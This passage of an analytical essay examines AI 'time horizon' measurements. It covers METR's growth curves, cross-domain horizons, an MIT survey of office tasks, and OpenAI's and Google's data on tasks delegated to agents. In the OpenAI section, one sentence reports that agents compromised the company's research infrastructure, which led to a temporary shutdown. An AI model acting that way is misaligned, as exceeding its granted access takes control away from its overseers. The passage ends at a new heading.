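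Lewis offers a different explanation for the bend. METR's suite joins very short single-step tasks (SWAA) to longer ones (HCAST), and the bend comes at about where AI models have finished the first group and start on the second. Longer tasks may separate AI models more sharply. If one model gets each step right 95% of the time and another 97%, they perform almost the same on single steps, but their success rates on a 20-step task are 36% and 54%. Steady improvement would then appear to speed up as AI models moved from one group to the other. The Epoch Capabilities Index could have the same problem, since the benchmarks added from 2024 on separate AI models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones.

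Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive, because a real acceleration would produce the same pattern. The close match between METR's horizons and Model 2's abilities does not resolve the question either, because both use all the tasks and assume that each task separates AI models equally sharply, apart from any differences that the curve f absorbs.

Lewis's argument is compatible with some claims about acceleration. "METR's horizons doubled faster after 2023 than before" concerns a defined quantity, so it is either true or false, but the broader claim that AI capability is accelerating requires a scale with equal intervals. A forecaster can avoid needing such a scale by predicting a specific result, such as the date when AI agents will complete half of some set of week-long tasks.

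### Growth curves that fit the same data

Even for the horizon itself, the data may not show whether growth is still speeding up. Moss fitted a single statistical model to all the task results up to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and tried four curves for how ability grows with release date. A straight line means the horizon grows exponentially, a quadratic curve means it grows faster than that, a power law can be faster or slower than exponential, and a saturating curve levels off. All four fitted almost equally well, with the same average error in predicted probabilities, but they gave very different forecasts.

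| Shape of growth in ability | 50% horizon reaches one month | 50% horizon reaches 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
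| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The dates are averages with 95% intervals and come from the version of the post with Moss's full forecasts. Some forecasters use the 125-year mark as a threshold for AI that can fully automate coding. The intervals are too narrow, as Moss acknowledges, because the analysis treats human times as exact. Moss also tried a curve on which horizons become infinite at a fixed date, and the data had no effect on the estimate of that date.

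Kwa objected that METR has data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, which some of the curves would fit badly. Moss added the older AI models, and the four curves still fitted about equally well, though none fitted the bend well. In a reply to the post, Korenblit, a data science student, allowed for errors in the human times and fitted a line with one break. The break came in early 2024, but the broken line fitted only slightly better than a straight one.

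These comparisons may make the curves look more alike than they are. Moss's statistical model allows each AI model to be better or worse than the trend for its date, so it can fit the task results well even if the trend has the wrong shape. Epoch AI used a more demanding test, which measured how well each curve predicted AI models released up to six months after the data it was fitted to. The results favored a speed-up when reasoning models arrived, but several accelerating curves did well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

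There is therefore fairly good evidence that METR's horizons began to grow faster around 2024, but poor evidence on whether the growth rate has kept rising since. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) argues that METR's data support a coming plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. On this account, the basic abilities of language models had already leveled off, and adding reasoning produced a temporary surge. After that paper and Moss's post appeared in February 2026, METR's chart continued to rise exponentially through May, which makes a ceiling near the level of late 2025 unlikely but doesn't exclude a higher one.

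More data of the same kind might not settle the question. According to *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a theoretical study of runaway AI progress, returns over a finite period can't in general show whether growth will explode, and time horizons are a poor tool for this purpose because they can become infinite while other measures of intelligence do not. Model A at the invented firm is an extreme case because it solves 55% of tickets however long they take, which makes its 50% time horizon infinite.

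## Time horizons outside software and across office work

The time a task takes humans predicts model success well across METR's software tasks as a whole. To support a forecast about jobs in general, it must also predict success on other tasks, including ones that involve images, physical movement or ordinary office documents.

In July 2025, METR published *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, in which Thomas Kwa and Vincent Cheng estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks in areas such as science questions, contest mathematics, competitive programming, computer use, driving and video understanding.

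### Nine benchmarks with different kinds of human time

METR had timed people on most of its own tasks, but few other benchmarks came with such data, so Kwa and Cheng used the best measure they could find for each. They used recorded times for some benchmarks and estimates for others. For questions about videos, they used the video's length. For Tesla's self-driving software, they used how long a car could drive before a person had to take over.

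Time horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but METR puts those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models were poor at perceiving what was on the screen. Physical tasks can be harder still, and Kwa puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

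Horizons grew at more similar rates, with a median doubling time of about 4 months and a range from 2.5 to 17. These rates still differ widely. Over two years, a horizon that doubles every 2.5 months grows more than 700-fold, while one that doubles every 17 months less than triples. Kwa and Cheng regard any single benchmark's result as noisy, so the finding that horizons grew exponentially in many domains is more reliable than any one of these rates.

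The model scores are now mainly of historical interest, particularly for computer use. OSWorld, one of the benchmarks, consists of short tasks in ordinary desktop programs. According to Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI*, people took a median of about 112 seconds per task and succeeded on about 73%, while the best models of the time scored a little over 40%. So a model could complete many hour-long programming tasks and still fail most two-minute desktop tasks.

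By mid-2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a revised version of OSWorld but completed only 20.6% of the tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which take people a median of 1.6 hours. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports a similar 21.2% for its largest model. The best models' time horizons on METR's software tasks were more than ten hours by then, so computer use was probably still well behind, although the two suites score attempts differently.

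### Why video length gives a poor horizon

Problems that take people longer were much harder for models in contest mathematics and competitive programming, but video length hardly affected how hard questions about videos were. A person may have to watch for an hour to answer a question about one scene, but the extra watching time doesn't make the question itself any harder than one about a short clip.

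A horizon computed from such questions can change greatly when the model improves only slightly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each doubling of a contest problem's length doubles the odds that a model fails, while each doubling of a video's length raises those odds by only 5%. If the model's success rate at a given length rises from 55% to 60%, its horizon grows by about a quarter on the contest problems and about 18-fold on the videos. If the model answers most questions correctly even about the longest videos, its 50% horizon is longer than any video in the benchmark and must be extrapolated.

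Kwa and Cheng required each doubling of task length to multiply the odds of failure by at least 1.28, which was meant to exclude cases where length predicts failure poorly. Nguyen and Fithian add that a single number for difficulty may still be useful even in those cases.

### Thousands of written office tasks

The broadest test of human time in ordinary jobs comes from MIT. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI answers to thousands of tasks from their own occupations. The figures below come from the July revision, which is larger than the preliminary version published in April.

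The tasks came from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists the tasks in each occupation. These are general activities, such as "train people in computer system use", and have no fixed length. In *Estimating time spent on work tasks*, Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) distinguish a task from an instance of it, which is one occasion of doing the task. O\*NET has data on how often workers do a task, but not on how long each instance takes.

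Mertens and colleagues therefore had to produce instances and ask people how long each would take. They had GPT-4 select the O\*NET tasks on which a text-only model could save more than 10% of a worker's time, which left 11,768 of 18,786 tasks. GPT-5 then wrote six instances of each task, each about 150 words long. Each instance had to contain all the necessary information and require only a written answer. The published results cover 12,078 instances of 6,648 tasks.

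The answers, each limited to 700 words, came from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. For each instance, a US worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation confirmed that it was realistic, rated answers from five models, and estimated how long the work would take a person. The workers, who weren't told that the answers were AI-generated, scored each one from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant that a manager would accept it without edits. The researchers discarded and replaced about 43% of the data they first collected, because of problems such as failed attention checks and implausible times, and ended up with 60,845 ratings.

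Workers rated 60% of the answers at least minimally sufficient, 50% at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% better than an average worker's. Success depended only weakly on how long a task takes a human. A tenfold increase in that time lowered the log-odds of success by 0.27, enough to reduce a 60% success rate to 53%. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve to METR's original data, the drop was 1.08, which would reduce 60% to 34%.

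The relationship between human time and success was weak in all 22 job families, and in about half of them it was not statistically significant. The steepest drop was 0.39, in personal care and service, where doubling the human time multiplied the odds of failure by only about 1.12. The figure for the whole survey was about 1.08. Both are well below Kwa and Cheng's minimum of 1.28, so by METR's rule a time horizon is not a sound measure for these tasks.

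The 60% success rate also isn't the share of working time that AI could take over, because each task counts about equally regardless of how long it takes. On a widely used measure, 44% of massage therapists' tasks are exposed to AI, including keeping records and planning treatments, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues estimate that these tasks take up only 16% of working time. Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 occupations ranked as most exposed. The weights partly depend on a language model's judgment of which of two tasks takes longer, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the share of tasks exposed to AI can clearly be very different from the share of working time.

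### Crashing waves and rising tides

The MIT paper's title refers to two patterns of automation. In a crashing wave, AI overtakes people on a narrow band of task lengths at a time. Success is near certain below the band and rare above it, and the band moves towards longer tasks as models improve. In a rising tide, success improves by a similar amount at every task length.

The table compares the wave and the tide. The wave is an invented example in which the log-odds of success drop by 4 for each tenfold increase in human time. The tide starts from a 60% success rate on one-hour tasks and uses the survey's slope and its estimate of a year's progress.

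| Human time | Wave: before | Wave: after | Tide: before | Tide: after one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 98% | nearly 100% | 66% | 75% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 98% | 60% | 69% |
| 10 hours | 2% | 50% | 53% | 63% |
| 100 hours | nearly 0% | 2% | 47% | 57% |

If automation comes in waves and a worker's job consists mostly of ten-hour tasks, AI may fail at nearly all of them until shortly before it can do most of them. Workers with longer tasks have more time to prepare, and moving to longer projects gives some protection. An employer can use task length to decide what to delegate, and may find AI nearly useless in one department while it takes over most of the work in another.

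If AI progress is a rising tide, AI becomes useful for part of almost every text-based job at about the same time. Workers get more warning, but moving to longer tasks protects them very little. Employers can't use task length to decide what to give AI, because failures occur at every length, and someone has to check even the short tasks. Mertens and colleagues conclude that governments and firms probably have several years to adapt, but that there will be few text-based tasks AI can't do.

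A flat slope does not by itself mean slow change, however. How fast a worker's tasks become automatable depends on how much success on those tasks rises each year, and in a tide, success can rise quickly at every task length. In the survey, success rises by 0.41 log-odds a year, so tasks of a given length would take almost 11 years to go from 10% success to 90%. METR's recent data have a slope of about 1.4 for a strong model and a doubling time of 131 days since 2023, so the same change would take nearly four years. That is much faster than in the survey, but much more gradual than in the invented wave.

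The survey doesn't rule out abrupt changes on individual tasks either. If a model's repeated attempts at an office task usually have the same outcome, as they do on METR's suite, a new model could reliably complete a task that earlier models almost always failed, even if the average success rate for tasks of that length rose by only a few points. People who do that task would see a sudden change that they couldn't have predicted from the task's length.

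### Progress over time in the survey

Mertens and colleagues estimated the trend in success rates from the best models of each quarter between spring 2024 and summer 2025. The success rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% to just over 70%. Across tasks that take five minutes to 24 hours, the success rate rose by 8 to 10 percentage points a year, and the failure rate was falling fast enough to halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years.

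Newer models improved by about the same amount on short and long tasks. Larger models had a big advantage over smaller ones on short tasks, but it shrank as tasks got longer. This shrinking advantage shows that the survey could detect when a gap between groups of models varied with task length, which makes the uniform improvement over time more convincing.

The researchers also calculated that the task length at which models reach a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months. This is much faster than METR's trend, mostly because success fell only slightly with task length. If it fell as steeply as in METR's original data, the same yearly improvement in log-odds would give a doubling time of about nine and a half months. Mertens and colleagues point out that doubling times depend on this slope, and prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates.

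The survey's formula also produces some very strange horizons. It gives a leading model released in early August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, while METR's figure for GPT-5 is 214 minutes. The survey's 80% horizon for the same date is less than five minutes. The curve is so flat that it reaches 50% far beyond nearly all the tasks in the survey, so the 1,300-hour figure doesn't show that GPT-5 could do half of all eight-month office projects.

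If the trend continues, models will produce minimally sufficient answers to most of the survey's tasks 88% to 97% of the time by 2030. Mertens and colleagues treat this as an upper bound because growth in computing power may slow. The newest model in the survey dates from August 2025, and METR's software horizons have since grown several times over, so the survey can't be used to judge whether models improved at a similar pace on office work in 2026.

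### How the test itself could flatten the slope

The survey differs from METR's suite in more than subject matter.

| | METR's suite | Mertens and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | acts on a computer, often over many steps | writes one answer of up to 700 words |
| Who or what judges success | a program | one worker with experience of the job |
| Human time | timed attempts for most tasks, expert estimates for 29% | one worker's estimate for nearly every instance |
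| Drop in log-odds for ten times the human time | 1.08 | 0.27 |

Mertens and colleagues think the difference in slope may come from the tasks, because METR's tasks mostly have definite right answers, while much office work allows many acceptable ones. In their mathematical account, the slope depends on how many steps have to go right in sequence. If a task with ten times the work has many more such steps, success falls quickly, because one serious mistake ruins the result. If the extra work consists of fairly separate parts, a weak part may not spoil the others.

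Subject matter is a plausible main cause, but the results for computer jobs count against it. The survey's computer and mathematical occupations had a drop of only 0.29, almost the same as the survey as a whole. If software work is hard for models in proportion to its length, at least these jobs should look more like METR's suite. The test's format may therefore matter more than the occupation.

One of the survey's five-minute tasks asks for three restaurant bills with different discounts and tax rates. A worker rejected an answer because it had the wrong price for half a plate of calamari. A task in the one-week group asks for a nine-month training program for future managers, with a curriculum, selection criteria and a plan to measure results. The model only has to describe the program in 700 words. The worker's estimate of a week may include time for consultation, revision and detail that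 the prompt doesn't require.

If many long tasks are like this, the standard becomes easier to meet as human time increases, which flattens the slope. The word limit could also steepen the slope by making long tasks harder to answer well. Mertens and colleagues note that 84% of answers were under 600 words, so the limit probably didn't constrain most of them. But the prompt may have required only a short answer.

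Requiring the prompt to include all the information removes another source of difficulty. An employee preparing a report may have to find the right files, notice that two of them conflict, and ask a colleague which is correct. These demands probably increase with the length of a project, but the survey prompts supply the facts. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view about how AI capabilities could overtake human workers* (2026), which announced the survey results, mentions that AI was still failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. That success rate of under 5% is far below the 60% acceptance rate for written answers, although the freelance projects also differed in subject and difficulty.

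Random errors in estimates of human time make any relationship with human time look weaker. Mertens and colleagues tested this effect by starting from METR's slope and adding errors to the times in their survey. The slope fell to 0.27 only when the typical error reached a factor of 5.5, which they consider implausibly large.

That test probably understates the problem, because it adds errors to the reported times as if they were correct, when they already contain the workers' errors. As a rough rule, the observed slope equals the true slope multiplied by the share of the variation in log time that is real. A true slope of 1.08 would therefore appear as 0.27 if only a quarter of the variation were real. The reported times range from half an hour at the 10th percentile to 25 hours at the 90th. If errors made up three-quarters of the variation in log time, the typical error would be a factor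 of about 2.4.

Errors that large are quite possible. Barry's figures for METR's expert estimates imply that they were typically off by a factor of about 2.1. If the survey's estimates had similar errors, METR's slope of 1.08 would appear as about 0.54. The survey's workers knew their occupations, but each estimated a whole job from a short description, and there was usually no second estimate to compare it with.

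Mistaken worker ratings can flatten the slope as well. Suppose workers accept 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones. If 60% of answers are good, they accept 60% overall. For tasks ten times as long, the share of good answers would fall to 34% under METR's slope, but workers would still accept 47%. The measured drop in log-odds would be 0.53 instead of 1.08. These acceptance rates are invented, but reviewers do disagree a lot, as METR found when maintainers rejected human fixes that their own projects had already merged.

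If both kinds of error were as large as in these examples, a true slope of 1.08 would appear as about 0.27, which is the survey's result. Two ordinary kinds of error could therefore produce the whole difference, though this calculation doesn't show that the true slope is 1.08.

Some evidence counts against carelessness as the explanation. The slope was 0.267 for workers who passed every attention check and 0.272 for those who failed one. If inattentive workers had flattened the curve, the slope should have been steeper for the attentive group. But attentive workers can still misjudge how long a project takes or overlook a mistake in an answer, so much of the problem remains unresolved.

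Two other explanations are easier to dismiss. Tasks that take only seconds account for little of the slope in METR's suite, which changed only from 1.08 to 0.99 when the shortest tasks were left out. Nearly all the individual models' curves in the survey were flat, so combining the models in one curve did not hide many steep ones.

### Office tasks with files and strict scoring

METR's scoring could also make length look more important than it is. A program that accepts only complete solutions gives an agent that makes one mistake near the end the same score as one that does nothing, and longer tasks have more places for such a mistake. In *OSWorld 2.0*, the share of tasks that agents fully completed fell towards zero on the longest ones, while their scores for partial progress stayed high. The agents and tasks were the same under both scoring rules, so at least part of a steep drop in success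 with task length can come from the scoring rule.

The closest to a middle case is a set of 100 office tasks from the Chinese company Baidu. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked office workers to suggest realistic jobs, including editing documents, spreadsheets and presentations. Agents had to produce the finished files, and a program checked them against about 20 requirements per task. At least two people did each task without AI, and the researchers averaged the two shortest valid times to get its human time. Across all tasks, the average human time was 2.3 hours.

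Both people and models scored lower on tasks that took people longer. People averaged 27.8 out of 100, counting only the best human attempt at each task, and the best model, GLM-5.2, scored 17.9. The scoring was very strict, and a file that failed any basic usability check got zero, including some files made by people. Even the best human attempts scored zero on 29% of the tasks.

Zhou and colleagues write that the decline was particularly pronounced for models, but their totals suggest that this varied by model. They also report scores weighted by human time, apparently by multiplying each task's score by its hours. Dividing those by the average time gives an average that gives longer tasks more weight. This weighted average is 16% lower than the ordinary average for humans and 28% lower for GLM-5.2, but only 15% lower for Qwen3.7-Plus and 4% lower for MiniMax M3.

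Longer office tasks therefore seem harder for agents when they must produce real files and the task times are measured, but people also find longer tasks harder to complete to the required standard. The set is too small to give a precise slope, and its selection process favored long tasks, so it can't show how steeply difficulty rises with task length across office work. A better test would give agents the same timed tasks twice, once as written questions and once with the files and software, and have both workers and a program judge the results.

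## Research tasks delegated to agents inside OpenAI and Google

Mertens and colleagues tested models on office tasks that GPT-5 had written. AI companies can use real tasks instead, because their researchers give work to agents every day, with the actual files and software. OpenAI and Google have both published figures on how often agents complete such *delegated tasks*, meaning real work that a person chose to hand to an agent. Nobody designed these tasks to suit an automatic grader, which removes one source of bias in test suites. But the data include only tasks that a researcher thought worth giving to an agent, and this selection introduces a different bias.

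### How OpenAI counts a success

OpenAI described its measurements in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) and published newer figures in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026). "Jagged" commonly describes AI's uneven abilities. *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for models that match experts on many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple.

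The data come from the coding agents that people in OpenAI's research organization use, including some who build infrastructure or manage projects. OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", presumably an AI agent that examines the record of a task and decides how it turned out. It grouped tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes and chart points with fewer than 50 sessions or fewer than 50 users.

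OpenAI didn't say in its September account who or what estimated the human times, and it may have been an AI model. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues used an automated pipeline to study how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and they also report how many hours an experienced person would need for the requests. Nothing suggests that anyone timed a person doing the researchers' tasks, so the time bands are probably no more accurate than the annotators' guesses on SWE-bench Verified.

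Leaving out uncertain outcomes can change the success rate a lot. Suppose that out of 100 tasks, 40 clearly succeed, 20 clearly fail and 40 are unclear. The reported rate would be 40 out of 60, or 67%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 80%. Research probably produces many unclear cases, such as a proposed explanation for a surprising result, and these may be more common in some kinds of work.

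### Length and kind of work

The November figures count a task as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these rates:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI also compared agents' success rates across types of work between August 1 and October 18. Agents succeeded without intervention on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

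In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) counts the remaining 75% of complex inference coding tasks as failures, but some of them may have succeeded after a researcher stepped in. In September, OpenAI reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months had involved at least one intervention. If that were still true in October, the 35% that succeeded unaided would be less than half of all successes, so the total success rate would be above 70%. OpenAI has since changed its method, so this is only a rough guide.

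OpenAI claimed in the same September post that it had built an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Because this definition allows for human direction, the claim can be true even if agents finish only a third of day-long tasks by themselves.

Monitoring and inference code differ by 54 percentage points and the two time bands by only 11, but comparing these gaps is not a fair way to judge whether the kind of work matters more than its length. The time bands are adjacent, with typical lengths of about 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so the 11 points reflect a single doubling. The two kinds of work are probably near the extremes among those OpenAI tracked, which makes the gap between them look large. They may also differ in length, since a person could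 take a few minutes to check a training run and several days to change the serving code.

Length could not easily explain the whole gap, however. The log-odds of success in October fall by 0.46 between the two bands and by 2.42 between monitoring and inference code. At the same rate, a fall of 2.42 would require 5.3 doublings of human time, so the inference tasks would have to take people nearly 40 times as long as the monitoring tasks. That isn't impossible, but the kind of work probably accounts for a good part of the difference.

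Some of the difference could also come from how success is counted. Most checks on a training run may find nothing wrong. If four runs in five have no problem, an agent that never raises an alarm is right 80% of the time. Researchers also have little reason to interrupt an agent watching a run, but they often comment on draft code, and each comment might count as an intervention. OpenAI's figures would then partly reflect how people supervise each kind of work.

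Task length has a much larger effect here than in the MIT survey. Doubling the human time multiplied the odds of not finishing unaided by about 1.6 in October and about 2 in March, compared with about 1.5 for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's suite and 1.08 for the survey's written answers. Delegated research tasks, which require an agent to work with real files and code, therefore look more like METR's tasks than like the survey's. Two time bands are weak evidence for this. If each had contained only 50 independent sessions in October, the standard error of the gap between them would be about 10 points, nearly as large as the gap. However, each band probably contained many more sessions, and the gap was almost the same in March, at 10 points.

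### Selection by delegation

People tend to give agents the work they expect agents to do well. A researcher who has seen an agent ruin a delicate piece of code will write the next one by hand, and that task never enters the data. Agents therefore probably succeed more often on delegated tasks than they would on all the research organization's tasks of the same length.

This bias changes in size as models improve and people learn what to delegate, so it can also distort the trend. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI warned of this because its researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents between March and October.

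A hypothetical example shows how wrong the trend can be. Each month, a team has 100 tasks that would each take a person two to four hours. Of these, 40 are routine and 60 are hard.

| | At first | Researchers choose better | Agents improve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks delegated | 30 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard tasks delegated | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Success on routine tasks | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| Success on hard tasks | 10% | 10% | 20% |
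| Success on delegated tasks | 48% | 60% | 44% |
| Success if the team delegated everything | 30% | 30% | 44% |

In the middle column, the agents are no better than before, but measured success rises from 48% to 60% because the researchers have stopped giving them hard tasks. In the last column, the agents have improved at both kinds of task, and the researchers delegate every task to them. Measured success falls to 44%, although the number of tasks the agents finish each month rises from 19 to 44.

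Time bands don't remove this problem, because all 100 tasks are in the same band. Researchers can also change which tasks fall in a band. If they learn to split a two-day project into three-hour pieces with clear instructions, the two-to-four-hour band gains tasks that are easier than the old ones. If agents become cheap and easy to run in parallel, people may try them on tasks the agents will probably fail, since a failed attempt takes little of people's own time.

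There is good evidence that delegation changed a lot in 2026. Johnston and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one request estimated at more than eight hours of human work had grown nearly tenfold since the start of the year. These were outside users, but OpenAI's own researchers also delegated much more. The median researcher's daily use of agents was worth a little over $600 at OpenAI's list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. (Part of that increase could reflect more expensive models or changes in how the agents run.)

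If researchers were also handing over harder tasks within each time band, the rise from 23% to 46% understates how much the agents improved. But the rise could overstate their improvement if monitoring became a larger share of the work, because agents have a high success rate on monitoring tasks. In September, OpenAI reported that agents' activity had grown in every category of research since January, notably in technical help and in monitoring runs. If a tenth of the tasks in a band changed from inference code to monitoring, and the success rate for each kind of task stayed at its recent level, the band's success rate would rise by more than five points.

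Work at OpenAI was also disrupted between March and October. On July 20, the company temporarily shut down the service that hosts its training environments after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It restored the service with more restrictions. The shutdown and restrictions may have changed what researchers asked agents to do and how often the agents got stuck.

Better agents are still the most likely main reason for the rise. Unaided success doubled in one band and nearly tripled in the other within seven months, while models also improved quickly on fixed tests. But the size of the improvement is uncertain because the data on delegated tasks can't separate it from changes in delegation. OpenAI could separate the two by keeping a sample of March's tasks and running each new model on them, or by having agents attempt a random sample of all its researchers'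 work, including tasks the researchers would normally do themselves.

### Why 46% is not the share of work that AI can do

The 46% is a share of the delegated two-to-four-hour tasks whose outcomes OpenAI could determine. The share of all research work that agents could take over would have to be calculated from all tasks, including those researchers kept. If researchers delegated a quarter of their two-to-four-hour tasks and agents finished 46% of those unaided, agents would be doing about 12% of all tasks of that length. If researchers delegated half and the success rate stayed the same, agents would be doing 23%.

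The tasks that people keep may also determine how quickly research advances. High-level planning still made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced in August, and the company says people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. METR's November tests suggest that judgment remains a weakness, since AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff and the staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

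Google's safety report for its Gemini 4 Argon model, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds that some components of AI research and development are becoming automated while people remain involved, but that the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly.

But an agent can be very useful even when it needs help to finish tasks. When OpenAI surveyed its researchers, the median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep the best coding agents. The question was hypothetical and people may have exaggerated, but they would be unlikely to answer this way if the agents were useful only in the 46% of cases where they needed no help.

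### Naam's comparison with METR's chart

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (November 21, 2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses company data to challenge METR's chart. Naam argues that forecasts based on METR's time horizons greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research, partly because benchmarks favor tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong. Naam had already questioned, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), whether AI will rapidly improve itself.

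Naam compares real-world horizons with METR horizons at 80% success. The real-world horizons come from OpenAI's November data and Google's internal figures in the Gemini 4 Argon model card. Naam estimates the horizons models would have on METR's chart from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. These estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For AI 2027, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios are 111 and 114.

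Another of Naam's comparisons implies that the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. For the best models on September 1, Naam's conversion gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times the central estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. If the ratios of 33 and 41 are based on the same two estimates, the converted horizons for the companies' own models are between six and seven hours.

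For OpenAI, the gap is 33-fold or 133-fold, depending on which models' benchmark results are used. The 33-fold figure is fairer, because OpenAI's researchers may not have been using the best model in the world on a given date.

### Testing the comparison

Both sides of Naam's comparison are indirect measurements. On the METR side, an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours would imply a 50% horizon of more than 60 hours if the curve were as shallow as Claude Opus 4.6's. METR's 228-task suite can reliably measure only up to 16 hours. METR's November update added longer and more open-ended tasks, but the ratios of 33 and 41 rely on the conversion from the index.

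The 80% horizon inside OpenAI is also hard to determine because the published success rates for tasks of more than two hours are all well below 80%. A straight line through the log-odds of the two October bands reaches 80% at about 16 minutes, close to Naam's 12. But small errors in the rates change this result a lot. If the success rate in the longer band were 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes, and if it were 38%, less than 7 minutes. (A lower success rate gives a longer horizon because it makes the line steeper.) An estimate that also used results on shorter tasks would be steadier.

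The same lines cast doubt on Naam's claim that real-world progress is much slower than METR's trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. The 80% horizon calculated from the two bands also grew little, from 13 to 16 minutes between March and October. But the 50% horizon, which lies much closer to the measured bands, grew from about 51 minutes to 2 hours 13 minutes. That is a doubling time of about five months, not far from the 131 days on METR's chart since 2023. Both calculations use the same four percentages, which are all affected by changes in delegation, so they don't establish how fast progress was, but they show that the answer depends heavily on the chosen success rate.

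METR and OpenAI may also be measuring different people's time. METR estimates how long a task takes someone new to the project. If OpenAI estimates how long it takes a researcher who already knows the code, its time estimate for the same task will be much shorter. Newcomers to METR's own repository needed over an hour more per issue than its maintainers did, so OpenAI's 12-minute horizon could correspond to about an hour and a half on METR's scale. That would shrink the gap from 33-fold to between four- and fivefold. The gap could therefore depend heavily on whose time is measured, though this conversion relies on only four issues and on a guess about OpenAI's estimates.

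OpenAI and METR also define success differently. METR leaves an agent alone until it finishes, but a researcher at OpenAI may interrupt to supply a missing fact or because the plan has changed. OpenAI then doesn't count the task as finished without intervention, even if the agent would have succeeded alone. Some work also passes METR's automatic tests even though a colleague would reject it, as the maintainers' reviews of SWE-bench patches showed. Both differences make OpenAI's internal horizon shorter than METR's for the same agent, though the second is more a fault in METR's measure than in OpenAI's.

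An addendum to Naam's post responds to three objections: that the Epoch Capabilities Index may not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and that some of the delegated tasks may have been impossible. The last objection could greatly affect the 80% horizon. If 15% of delegated tasks fail for reasons unrelated to their length, for example because the data a researcher asked for don't exist, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible tasks to reach 80% overall. With a curve like the one for Opus 4.6, this shortens the 80% horizon tenfold. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the horizon is about a third as long as it would be if none were, and if 20% are impossible, no agent has an 80% horizon.

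Impossible tasks and familiarity with the code could together explain the whole 33-fold gap, though nobody has measured either at OpenAI. But if researchers mostly delegate tasks they expect agents to complete, an 80% horizon for all their work would be even shorter than 12 minutes, and Naam's ratios would be too small.

There is still a gap when the comparison uses neither the index nor the 80% threshold. On METR's suite, Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, has a 50% horizon of roughly 7 to 12 hours, depending on the correction for noisy human times. Inside OpenAI, the line through the October bands gives a horizon of just over 2 hours for agents that could use newer models. The gap is therefore at least three- to fivefold, before adjusting for differences in how the two organizations estimate time and judge success.

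Naam is therefore right that a METR horizon is not the length of research task that a company can hand to an agent and expect back finished, and METR agrees. There is much weaker evidence that METR's chart is wrong about what it measures, or that agents' abilities fall short of it by a factor of 33. A single 80% horizon for OpenAI's research also combines monitoring, where agents succeed 79% of the time, with inference code, where they succeed 25% of the time. A manager deciding what to delegate would learn more from those two success rates than from the 12-minute horizon.

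## AI research tasks with and without a checkable answer

METR has begun to test Naam's objection that benchmarks favor tasks with checkable answers. A task has a checkable answer if a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, for example by running tests on code or measuring its speed. Much of AI research has no such answer, since no program can determine whether a research question was worth asking. On November 20, 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results for both kinds of task, focusing on work that matters for automating AI research.

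### Week-long tasks

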